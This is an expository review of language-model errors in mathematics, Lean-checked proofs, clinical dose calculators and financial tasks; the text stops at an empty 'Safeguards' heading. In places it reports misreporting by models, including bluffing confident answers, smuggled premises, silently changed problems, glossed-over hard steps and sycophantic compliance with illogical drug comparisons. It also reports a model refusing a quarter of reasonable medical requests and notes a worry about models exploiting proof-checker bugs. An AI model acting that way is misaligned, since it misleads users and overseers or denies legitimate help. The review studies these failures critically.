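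They predicted higher accuracy when the task is common, when the correct answer is likely text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely text too. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature zero. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| What varied | Task | Accuracy, common or likely | Accuracy, rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin or a rare variant of it | 42% | 23% |
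| Answer | Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

In one example, the hidden sentence was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 decoded it correctly from a shift of 13 but produced a fluent, incorrect sentence from a shift of 12: "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

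McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the answer with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of an output is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is regardless of the input. Only one sentence fits a cipher, so the second factor should not matter. But if the model's grasp of the cipher is imperfect, it also gives some weight to sentences that do not quite fit. For example, if the right sentence has a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one has a fit of 0.1 but is 20 times as common, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the wrong sentence scores higher.

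The same thing happens in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. GPT-4 also added more accurately in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which fits this pattern. McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare cases are harder for a model, not impossible, and most of their prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

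Reasoning models depend less on familiarity. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which scored about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. Its accuracy on ciphers still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Harder tests also brought back a difference between common and rare versions of a task. When all the words on a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also wrote far more reasoning for some rare tasks than for their common versions, even where its accuracy was almost the same.

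Later studies of ciphers suggest an explanation for the effect. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked small open models which shift had produced a string of random letters. Random letters give no reason to prefer any shift, but each model favoured some. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a prompt containing a general strategy helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because it explained what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. The models could therefore do better on rare shifts than their usual answers suggested, but all the models in these studies are weaker than the best current ones. GPT-6.2 Astra scores nearly perfectly on simple symbolic tasks, so there is little room for a large effect on problems that easy.

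### What the theories predict about contradictions

The theorem of Xu and colleagues does not help predict whether a model will give contradictory answers to ordinary mathematical questions. A model can be wrong about f and still give the same answer every time, and the proof does not address pairs of logically linked questions.

The theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts that a calibrated model will give inconsistent answers about an arbitrary fact it has not learned, because it spreads its probability over many possible answers. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. In mathematics, the same inconsistency should appear in invented references and in calculations for which the model has no working method. Right-or-wrong grading explains why the model gives each answer confidently instead of expressing uncertainty. The theory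 leaves out questions that depend on unstated context, so it does not explain why a model might give two answers to one of them.

*Embers of Autoregression* predicts that models' errors will lean towards familiar text. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one list but also answered 30 for a list of 29, and 30 appears far more often in text than 29. If the longer list were the shorter one with a letter added, the two answers would contradict each other. When a model's wrong answers are scattered, it is probably guessing, while repeated errors in favour of a well-known number or formula suggest that familiarity is the cause. Rewording a question should have less effect than changing the task or the answer, since the probability of the input mattered least.

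An external proof checker can determine whether a formal proof is valid, but it does not remove the bound of Kalai and colleagues. The bound depends on m, which measures how well the model's own probabilities distinguish valid responses from errors, and the checker does not change those probabilities. The model may write just as many false proofs as before, though the checker can stop them from reaching the user.

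## Research mathematics and computer-checked proof

In 2026, language models answered questions that no mathematician had been able to answer. These successes are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only reproduce familiar text, but tests that count every attempt also show many failures.

### New results in 2026

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which Williams describes as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, a 10 × 10 grid with unit spacing has 100 points and 180 such pairs. He conjectured that even in the best arrangements, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows appreciably faster.

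Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 followed in July with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found it.

In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

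These results rule out the strongest form of missing understanding, in which a model can only repeat arguments from its training text with small changes. Nobody had published these arguments, and a correct proof this long, unlike a correct yes-or-no answer, cannot be a lucky guess. A model could still lack particular concepts, and the Riemann proof does not show what Claude would have achieved without Alpöge.

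Claims that a result is new also need checking. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom did not know about. Bloom was much more impressed by ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, and rated them above the unit distance counterexample.

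A published success may also be the best of many attempts. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that for some research problems in February 2026, the company presented the best of a few attempts, as selected by human judgment. Such a success is evidence of ability, but it reflects the chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts (pass@k) rather than in a single attempt.

### Success rates when every attempt counts

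On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the papers cover about 9% of them. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems attempted, and solutions of special cases for another 27%. By 10 October, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

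Repeated attempts at each problem probably don't explain most of these successes. OpenAI told reporters that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Leech and colleagues do not report how often the model responded that it had found no proof, so the other 91% were not necessarily hallucinations.

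#### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives a better idea of how often AI proofs are wrong. Its problems come from researchers who have solved them but not published the solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests of four AI systems on ten problems from the second set. At least two experts graded each of the 39 resulting solutions. At least one system solved seven of the problems, counting solutions that needed only minor revisions.

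Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved six or seven problems. The number is uncertain because some solutions were close to the pass mark. ProofCouncil uses the same ChatGPT model that solved four or five problems in OpenAI's own system, but it can also consult models such as Claude and Gemini when it gets stuck.

The problems were harder for models than a random selection would have been. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted problems that no standard approach would solve, and no model they tried beforehand, including GPT-5.5, solved any of the final ten within 30 minutes.

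The table adds results from the third set, in October, as *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives them.

| System | Solved in June, out of 10 | Solved in October, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| ChatGPT-5.5 Pro | 4 or 5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 7 |
| MerLean | – | 4 |
| Siege (built on Claude Opus 5.5) | – | 3 |
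| Humanize (open-weight) | – | 0 |

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two sets, because both the problems and the scoring changed. In October, a wrong proof could lose up to one point and a blank submission scored zero, so the scoring no longer rewarded bluffing as right-or-wrong grading does. Siege submitted nothing for five problems, and three of its other five solutions counted as correct.

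Ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A system that solved half of all such problems would solve at least seven out of ten about 17% of the time.

#### TheoPhysEval

Models do better on well-defined calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Many of the problems adapt a calculation from a recent paper, for example by moving it from five-dimensional spacetime to four, so that nobody can look up the answer.

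With web search and the ability to run programs, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per answer. Without web search it still scored 92%, so it had evidently learned much of the relevant literature in training.

After the final runs, the researchers found that two prompts had left a convention unstated, so their answer key accepts the different choices the agents made. A stricter key could have marked valid answers as errors.

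GPT-6 Astra's 98% here and its 70% in First Proof measure different things. Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so a flawed derivation that reached the right number would have earned full credit. They also kept problems that agents could solve.

### How research-level proofs fail

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) identifies four kinds of failure from comments by the mathematicians who posed First Proof's first set of problems. The last column of the table gives simpler, invented examples.

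| Failure | Example from the first set | Simpler example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Citing lemmas by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel that do not exist | Citing "Euler's theorem on odd squares" when there is no such theorem |
| Smuggled premise | Calling a false claim about two probability distributions "a fundamental result" | "It is well known that x² is at least x", which is false for x = 1/2 |
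| Silent change to the problem | Using the target distribution to define a random process, which the problem had forbidden | Proving a claim about all whole numbers only for the even ones |
| Local steps that do not add up | Smoothing a surface near each corner without checking that the pieces fit together | Giving the ends of each side of a triangle different colours, with only two colours available |

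In the last example, each side can have ends of different colours, but not all three sides can at once. A reader who checks the sides one at a time will find nothing wrong.

Smuggled premises are also easy to miss because all the reasoning after them may be correct. The example in the table comes from a question about a probability distribution used in quantum field theory. The question was whether the distribution is equivalent to a shifted version of itself, meaning that both assign zero probability to the same events. The two are not equivalent, but the model claimed that the original distribution was equivalent to a simpler one, which is false in three dimensions, and reasoned correctly from that premise to the wrong answer.

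Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also audited eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of the questions. None was correct, and each contained at least one smuggled premise. They could not match six of the 22 references to a paper, but they did not confirm that any citation was invented. Looking up sources would therefore not have repaired these proofs.

An automatic search for phrases such as "well known" and "standard argument", followed by a check by a second model, found smuggled premises in only four of the eight. In the other four, the original model used no such phrase but applied a real theorem or formula where it does not hold.

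Eight proofs are too few to establish how common each failure is. The researchers also chose the three questions as examples of invented citations or unjustified premises, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was weaker than the best models of the time. But in June, the experts in Abouzaid and colleagues' work noticed similar faults in much stronger systems. Those systems' solutions often explained routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, and some cited papers that did not contain the claimed result.

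In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on formal proofs that required no specialist knowledge. The models often wrote proofs containing errors that they rejected when they saw the same step alone. For instance, a model might reject the inference from "if it rained, the road is wet" and "the road is wet" to "it rained", yet use an inference of that form in a proof. Missing understanding is a poor explanation for such a mistake, as it was for most of Claude's shortcuts on the Putnam problems.

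Many systems therefore use additional models as checkers. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a case where Gemini 3.1 Pro declared a problem solved with the value 3/5 and dismissed a known bound of 2/3 as too loose. Both claims were false. Two checking models rejected the proof for mathematical reasons, but the third returned only a technical error, which the system recorded as a rejection, as it would have done even if the proof had been correct.

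### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker such as Lean verifies a proof without relying on a model's judgement. The author writes the statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, however the author found the argument.

A bug in the kernel or an extra assumption hidden in the code could let a false proof through. The formal statement might also differ from the intended one. The checks on the 17-million-line Riemann proof addressed all three possibilities.

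Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out added assumptions and gaps covered by Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, but Breitner had not seen any model try this without being asked to. Several independently written checkers accepted the Riemann proof, including Breitner's own, con-leche. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

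The Lean and Mathlib communities also used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem exactly matched the version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Experts had carefully vetted that version. A small omission can make such a statement false. For example, the zeta function is zero at −2, so the statement would be false without the exception for −2, −4, −6 and so on.

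### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A translation error can also make a statement too easy to prove. Suppose a model translates a theorem about whole numbers into Lean and accidentally requires n to be both greater than 5 and less than 5. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, even 0 = 1. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) cites audits that found similar faults in published collections of formal statements, including missing conditions and statements with no content.

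Li and colleagues explain why it is not enough to test a new formal version by proving that it and a trusted version written by experts imply each other. "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" are unrelated, but Lean's library contains proofs of both, so a model can prove that each implies the other by ignoring the premise and proving the conclusion directly.

Li and colleagues tested a language model on 104 pairs of statements that did not mean the same thing. Under two of four prompts, it proved each statement from the other in about two in five pairs. Lean correctly accepted these proofs, but they did not show that the statements meant the same thing.

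Their remedy is to inspect how each proof gets from one statement to the other. It may use only four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic
- rewriting with an equation or equivalence from the library, for example to turn x + y = z into y + x = z
- changing variables
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping one of its conclusions

A proof fails this inspection if it does not use the statement it starts from. The method accepted none of the 104 mismatched pairs and, under the best prompt, 330 of the 407 matching ones. It therefore errs toward rejection, and a rejection does not prove that two statements differ. It would also accept a new version that copied a mistake from the trusted one.

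A new result often has no trusted formal version, so a mathematician has to read the formal statement. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's October release, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some statements are easy to check. For example, the result that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8 has a nine-line formal statement that uses Mathlib's definition of the function.

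### Valid proofs of a different argument

Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written argument that it is supposed to confirm. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of the true statement that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1

The faulty proof factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors were never negative. At x = 0, this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra to write the argument as a Lean proof that would compile, and it produced a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

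Astra could not have done exactly what was asked, because Lean would have rejected the false step. Its correction was useful to anyone who wanted to know whether the statement was true, but the fact that Lean accepted the corrected proof did not confirm the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written paper and the Lean proof for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. One estimate in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest version in Lean needs m + 5, so it is weaker than the paper's estimate. In another case, the paper and the Lean proof differed in both the estimate and the method of proving it.

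These differences do not cast doubt on the main theorem, because Lean checked a complete proof of it, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written paper is wrong. But the Lean proof does not cover the stronger estimate, so a mathematician who wants to use that estimate elsewhere still has to check the paper's argument. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Like the theorem that every model must hallucinate, this result gives no error rate for ordinary texts.

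The Riemann proof has no written version to compare with the Lean code. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one exceeded 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can be confident that the hypothesis is true, but they have yet to work out what they can learn from the proof about why it is true.

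## Consequences for medicine and finance

Lean can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but doctors and accountants have no comparable way to check a patient's dose or a company's accounts. Some of their work, such as applying a formula, is ordinary mathematics, and models fail at it for the reasons already described. The rest depends on clinical or professional judgement, for which mathematics is only an analogy.

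### Clinical scores and doses

Doctors use standard formulas and scoring rules, known as medical calculators, to estimate things like kidney function or the risk of a heart problem. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, for example, estimates how quickly a man's kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from his blood:

(140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

For an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4, this gives 53 × 48 / 100.8, or about 25 millilitres per minute.

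MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test, gives a model a patient's notes and asks for the result of one of 55 clinical calculators. The model must find the right values in the notes, know the formula and do the arithmetic. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) put the formula in the prompt, which raised GLM-4.6V's accuracy from 51.9% to 81.5%. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from formulas that the model had not memorised. Doctors look these formulas up too, which makes the shortfall less serious. Theory also predicts it, since the numbers in a clinical formula are largely arbitrary facts, like birthdays.

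Some of the questions were under-specified. For example, one formula for kidney function has a 2009 and a 2021 version, so a model could calculate correctly with one and be marked wrong because the answer key used the other.

In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) used computer programs for the formulas and the arithmetic. GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for each calculator, wrote a program and tested it on eight examples. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then only had to extract the values from each patient's notes.

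| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, question only | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to reason step by step | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, shown one worked example | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task, no programs | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to extract values, with GPT-5.5's programs | 86.7% |

One worked example doubled the untrained model's score, so the model could do much more than its results on the first two prompts suggested, although the example may also have given it the formula. Zhong and colleagues cite a score of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it could write and run code, so their system had no clear advantage over a stronger model with that ability.

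Of the system's 146 remaining errors, 80 came from extracting the wrong values and 66 from the programs. In one case, a patient with chest pain was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but Qwen3-8B did not infer that the patient had high cholesterol. This extraction error made the patient's heart risk score 4 instead of 5.

One of the program errors occurred in converting a dose of the steroid hydrocortisone into an equivalent dose of another steroid, dexamethasone. GPT-5.5's program searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". It found the shorter name inside the longer one, used the wrong conversion, and returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. Code removes run-to-run variation, but this program would calculate a dose about 19% too low for every patient on hydrocortisone.

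Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the test's calculators, including a misspelling of "liver disease" that removed the points for that condition from every affected patient's score. GPT-5.2 could probably score 95% to 97% with the formula, web search and other tools, assuming it would solve every question the weaker GLM-4.6V had solved.

### A dose 2.2 times too large

Suppose a five-year-old needs 15 mg of a medicine per kilogram of body weight, and the notes give the child's weight as 44 without a unit. The nurse meant pounds, so the child weighs about 20 kg and needs 20 × 15 = 300 mg. A model that assumes kilograms calculates 44 × 15 = 660 mg, more than twice the correct dose.

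The multiplication is correct, so a calculator would confirm it. Asking the model again may not help, because it will probably make the same assumption. The child's age helps reveal the error, since 44 kg would be extraordinarily heavy for a five-year-old.

Some conversion errors are much larger. The strength of skin patches containing fentanyl, a strong opioid, is given in micrograms per hour. Multiplying by 2.4 gives the equivalent daily dose of morphine in milligrams, but Krohn-Grimberghe found that MedCalc-Bench's code multiplied by 0.13. For a patch that releases 25 micrograms per hour, this gives 3.25 mg a day instead of 60 mg, about 18 times too low. A doctor who relied on the lower figure would badly underestimate how much opioid the patient was already taking. Grading against an answer key calculated with the 0.13 factor would also count the correct result as wrong.

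### Rewording medical questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rely on recognising familiar answers. They replaced the correct option in 100 multiple-choice exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 questions, and six models answered the original and altered versions of those.

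DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini's from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, though the paper's text and table do not match on which model lost how much.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the questions would have kept its score, because the clinical reasoning had not changed. But the new version is harder because it requires rejecting every other option, while someone answering the original can choose the best option without being sure about the others. The clinician who checked the questions excluded 32 of the 100, presumably because another option had become acceptable, which suggests that the wrong options were often close to right. Doctors might lose accuracy too, but the study did not test any. As with irrelevant clauses in word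 problems, the drop is evidence that models rely on familiar patterns, but the added difficulty may account for some of it. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy.

More recent models do very well on ordinary exam questions. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. These scores do not show that the models would cope better with a missing answer. As recently as November 2026, *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, described models as strong on specialist exam questions but weaker at complex medical reasoning.

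#### Typing errors and tone

Patients' messages are not written like exam questions. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the style of patients' messages in nine ways and asked four models for advice. The models, all now old, were GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. The messages came from 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions on Reddit.

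The table shows the increases that remained after Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted run-to-run variation, for the question of whether the patient should manage the problem at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed (percentage points) | Patient wrongly told to manage at home (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic, colourful language | +12.9 | +5.9 |
| Uncertain language | +9.8 | +2.3 |
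| Patient's gender swapped | +7.8 | +5.1 |
| Typing errors | +7.0 | +1.8 |
| Extra spaces | +6.4 | +3.1 |
| All capitals | +5.4 | +2.9 |

The result for extra spaces is good evidence of framing sensitivity, because spaces carry no information about an illness. Colourful language is harder to interpret. A patient's tone may indicate how severe the symptoms are, so a doctor might reasonably respond to it, whereas tone is irrelevant to the answer to an arithmetic problem. Llama-3-8B, a small model, wrote the colourful versions and classified the advice, which may have introduced errors.

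In a separate test, the models made a diagnosis from a case description or a simulated conversation, and clinicians' diagnoses served as the correct answers. Rewording lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, and extra spaces alone lowered it by 7 to 9 points.

### Comparing a drug with itself

Acetaminophen is the active ingredient in Tylenol, so it makes no sense to ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. A drug cannot be safer than itself, just as a number cannot be greater than itself. But a patient who doesn't know that the two names refer to the same drug could easily ask this question.

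*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models with requests of this kind about 50 drugs. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied every time, and Llama 3 8B complied 47 times. Llama 3 70B did best but rejected only 21 of the 50 requests. In earlier work, the same models had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly, so they had the necessary knowledge. Complying anyway is sycophancy, like writing fake proofs of false theorems, but the evidence here is clearer because the relevant fact is so simple.

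GPT-4 and GPT-4o did much better when Chen and colleagues told them that they could refuse and prompted them to recall the relevant facts. Each model then rejected 47 of the 50 requests and correctly explained why. But a user who knew to add such a reminder would probably not have made the request, so the developer of a medical service would have to add it.

Training GPT-4o mini on 300 examples of good refusals had a larger effect. The model then rejected all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples, compared with 12 before. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a similarly trained Llama 3 8B complied with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. Refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests would be a serious drawback in a clinic, although 20 requests are too few to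 estimate the rate well.

### Repeating a financial task

Financial firms may have to reproduce a decision for an auditor months later, so variation between runs can be a problem even when every answer is acceptable. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on three financial tasks, 16 times for each combination of model, task and temperature. At temperature zero, two small models, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, always produced identical text, while GPT-OSS-120B had only 12.5% consistency.

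Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, the maker of Granite, conclude that small models are better suited to regulated work, but their evidence is weak. Their measure treats two outputs as inconsistent if a single word changes, so it does not indicate accuracy. Five models are also too few to show that size caused the difference.

In a much larger study, *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, Wang and Wang (2025) compared the meaning of outputs as well as their wording. They ran three older OpenAI models 50 times on tasks such as classifying sentences from company reports, and collected more than 3.4 million outputs. When GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini judged whether a sentence was about the future, they gave the same answer in all 50 runs for over 92% of sentences. Predictions of future earnings varied much more, especially with the weaker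 models.

Repeated answers from the same model also agreed more often than answers from different human experts. Even when experts disagreed significantly about whether a piece of financial news was positive or negative, the models gave consistent answers 96.8% to 98.3% of the time. This comparison favours the models, because a single expert might also be very consistent. And if experts disagree because the text is ambiguous, a model's consistent answers may hide that ambiguity.

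#### Decisions that change and decisions that do not

Models that can look up records and take actions vary more from run to run. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gave models invented alerts about suspicious transactions and asked them whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate each one. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 82% of alerts, and Claude Opus 4 for 72%.

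The number of runs affects such figures. If a model chooses one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that k runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

For the same model, this is 73% over three runs and 43% over eight. Khatchadourian used three runs for some models and eight for others, so the models' scores are not directly comparable.

An average score can also stay stable while the answers to individual questions change. In *QuantEval* (2026), the scores of three models on financial questions varied by less than a percentage point across three runs. This is reassuring for someone choosing a model, but a customer might still get a different answer if the same question were run again.

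Even when a model repeats a decision, its actions can differ. Khatchadourian describes a trade record with a negative price, which Claude Sonnet 4 decided to quarantine in all three runs. It also called the tool that refers the case to a person in only one of those runs. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) points out that a model may also repeat a decision because it keeps overlooking the same fact.

### Tables, ratios and accounts

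*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests how accurately models use the tables in annual reports. Each problem hides a number in a sentence from a report, and the model has to recover it from the rest of the text. The table below gives results for three kinds of problem.

| Model | Look up one number | Combine two quantities, as in a ratio | Combine three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.0% | 94.1% | 80.0% |
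| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 77.8% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.7% | 53.3% | 10.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy declines as the reasoning becomes more complex. GPT-4.1's results clearly show this decline, but Gemini did better on ratios than on looking up a single number. The last column covers only ten problems, so the difference between Claude and Gemini there is a single answer.

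Llama's low scores are partly due to scale errors, such as writing "$150" instead of "$150 million". Correcting these would raise its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. Scale errors may also explain why it did better on ratios, which don't need a word like "million". In these errors, the model finds the right figure in the table but misses its unit, as in the dosing example.

Other mistakes came from choosing the wrong calculation. In one report, an investment fund had bought 90% of a venture that owned a shopping centre, and the models had to work out what the fund had paid. The shopping centre had cost $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 multiplied this by 0.9 and answered $55.9 million. But the venture had borrowed much of the money. A table showed that an 18.1% share of the debt was $7.2 million, so the total debt was about $39.8 million. Subtracting that from the price and taking 90%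 of the remainder gives about $20 million, close to the reported $20.2 million. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro found this method. The other two models could surely do the arithmetic, but they left out the debt.

#### Results from 2026

Newer tests have models produce complete pieces of professional work. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), nine models did 160 tasks for ten invented companies, such as explaining why two sets of records don't match. A typical task had about ten criteria, and each model attempted every task eight times. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average.

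No model completed more than 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), or more than 2.6% in all eight (pass^8). Variation between runs is therefore part of the problem, but it does not explain the many tasks that a model never completed. Benchek and colleagues examined low-scoring attempts by the three best models and classified 59% to 79% of the failures as reasoning failures.

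*Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) identifies the weak point more precisely by testing how well models record transactions in assets such as Bitcoin in a company's books. In the best of three attempts, the quantities were always right and the amounts were right 97.8% of the time. But even the best model produced a fully correct entry in at least one of three attempts for only 56.8% of cases. Most of the remaining errors were wrong accounts or missing lines. These are failures of accounting judgement, and the research on mathematical errors does little to explain them.

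In *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), models built financial spreadsheets from scratch, and the best system passed 16% of 101 tasks. That figure understates their numerical ability, because to pass, a spreadsheet also had to meet most of the more than 100 standards for things like layout and clear formulas. Still, on tasks of medium difficulty or harder, fewer than 60% of the spreadsheets had all the right numbers. The models made many errors by misreading instructions, for example by paying a full monthly salary twice a month.

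### How errors build up

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a task has n steps that must all be right, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the whole task is right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula often underestimates the chance of success because errors tend to cluster. If Claude Fable 5 had met each criterion in APEX-Accounting independently with a probability of 56.4%, it would have had a 0.3% chance of completing a ten-criterion task in one attempt and a 2.6% chance of completing it at least once in eight. It actually completed 20.1% of the tasks at least once, so it must have done some tasks well and others badly.

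One error in a financial forecast can make every later figure that depends on it wrong. One task in MBABench-2.0 is to forecast a company's finances for each of 3,653 days. If the spreadsheet fails to deduct a $100 expense from cash on one day, the cash balance is $100 too high on every later day.

#### Checks that break the chain

Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of steps, which gives it a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right. If a check after each step catches 90% of errors and the model then corrects them, the error rate falls to 0.1% and the chance rises to 90%. But if half of the errors are of a kind the check cannot detect, and it catches 90% of the rest, it catches only 45% of all errors, and the chance rises to about 58%.

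A second run of the same model may well have the same blind spot as the first, and *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that no check based on agreement can detect a consistently wrong answer. Using different models reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. While preparing their test, Zhang and colleagues asked three models from different companies whether each hidden number could be worked out from the report. Human experts agreed in 276 of the 287 cases where all three models answered yes, but in the other 11 all three were wrong.

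The best checks use different information. For example, a child's age can show that a weight must be in pounds. Accounting has a built-in check of this kind, because a company's assets must equal its debts plus the owners' share. If a spreadsheet deducts the $100 expense from profit but not from cash, the two sides differ by $100, which is easy to notice, but if it leaves the expense out of both, they still match. Choosing the wrong account can also leave the books balanced, so this check would miss many of the errors in Crypto Accounting Bench.

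### Safeguards

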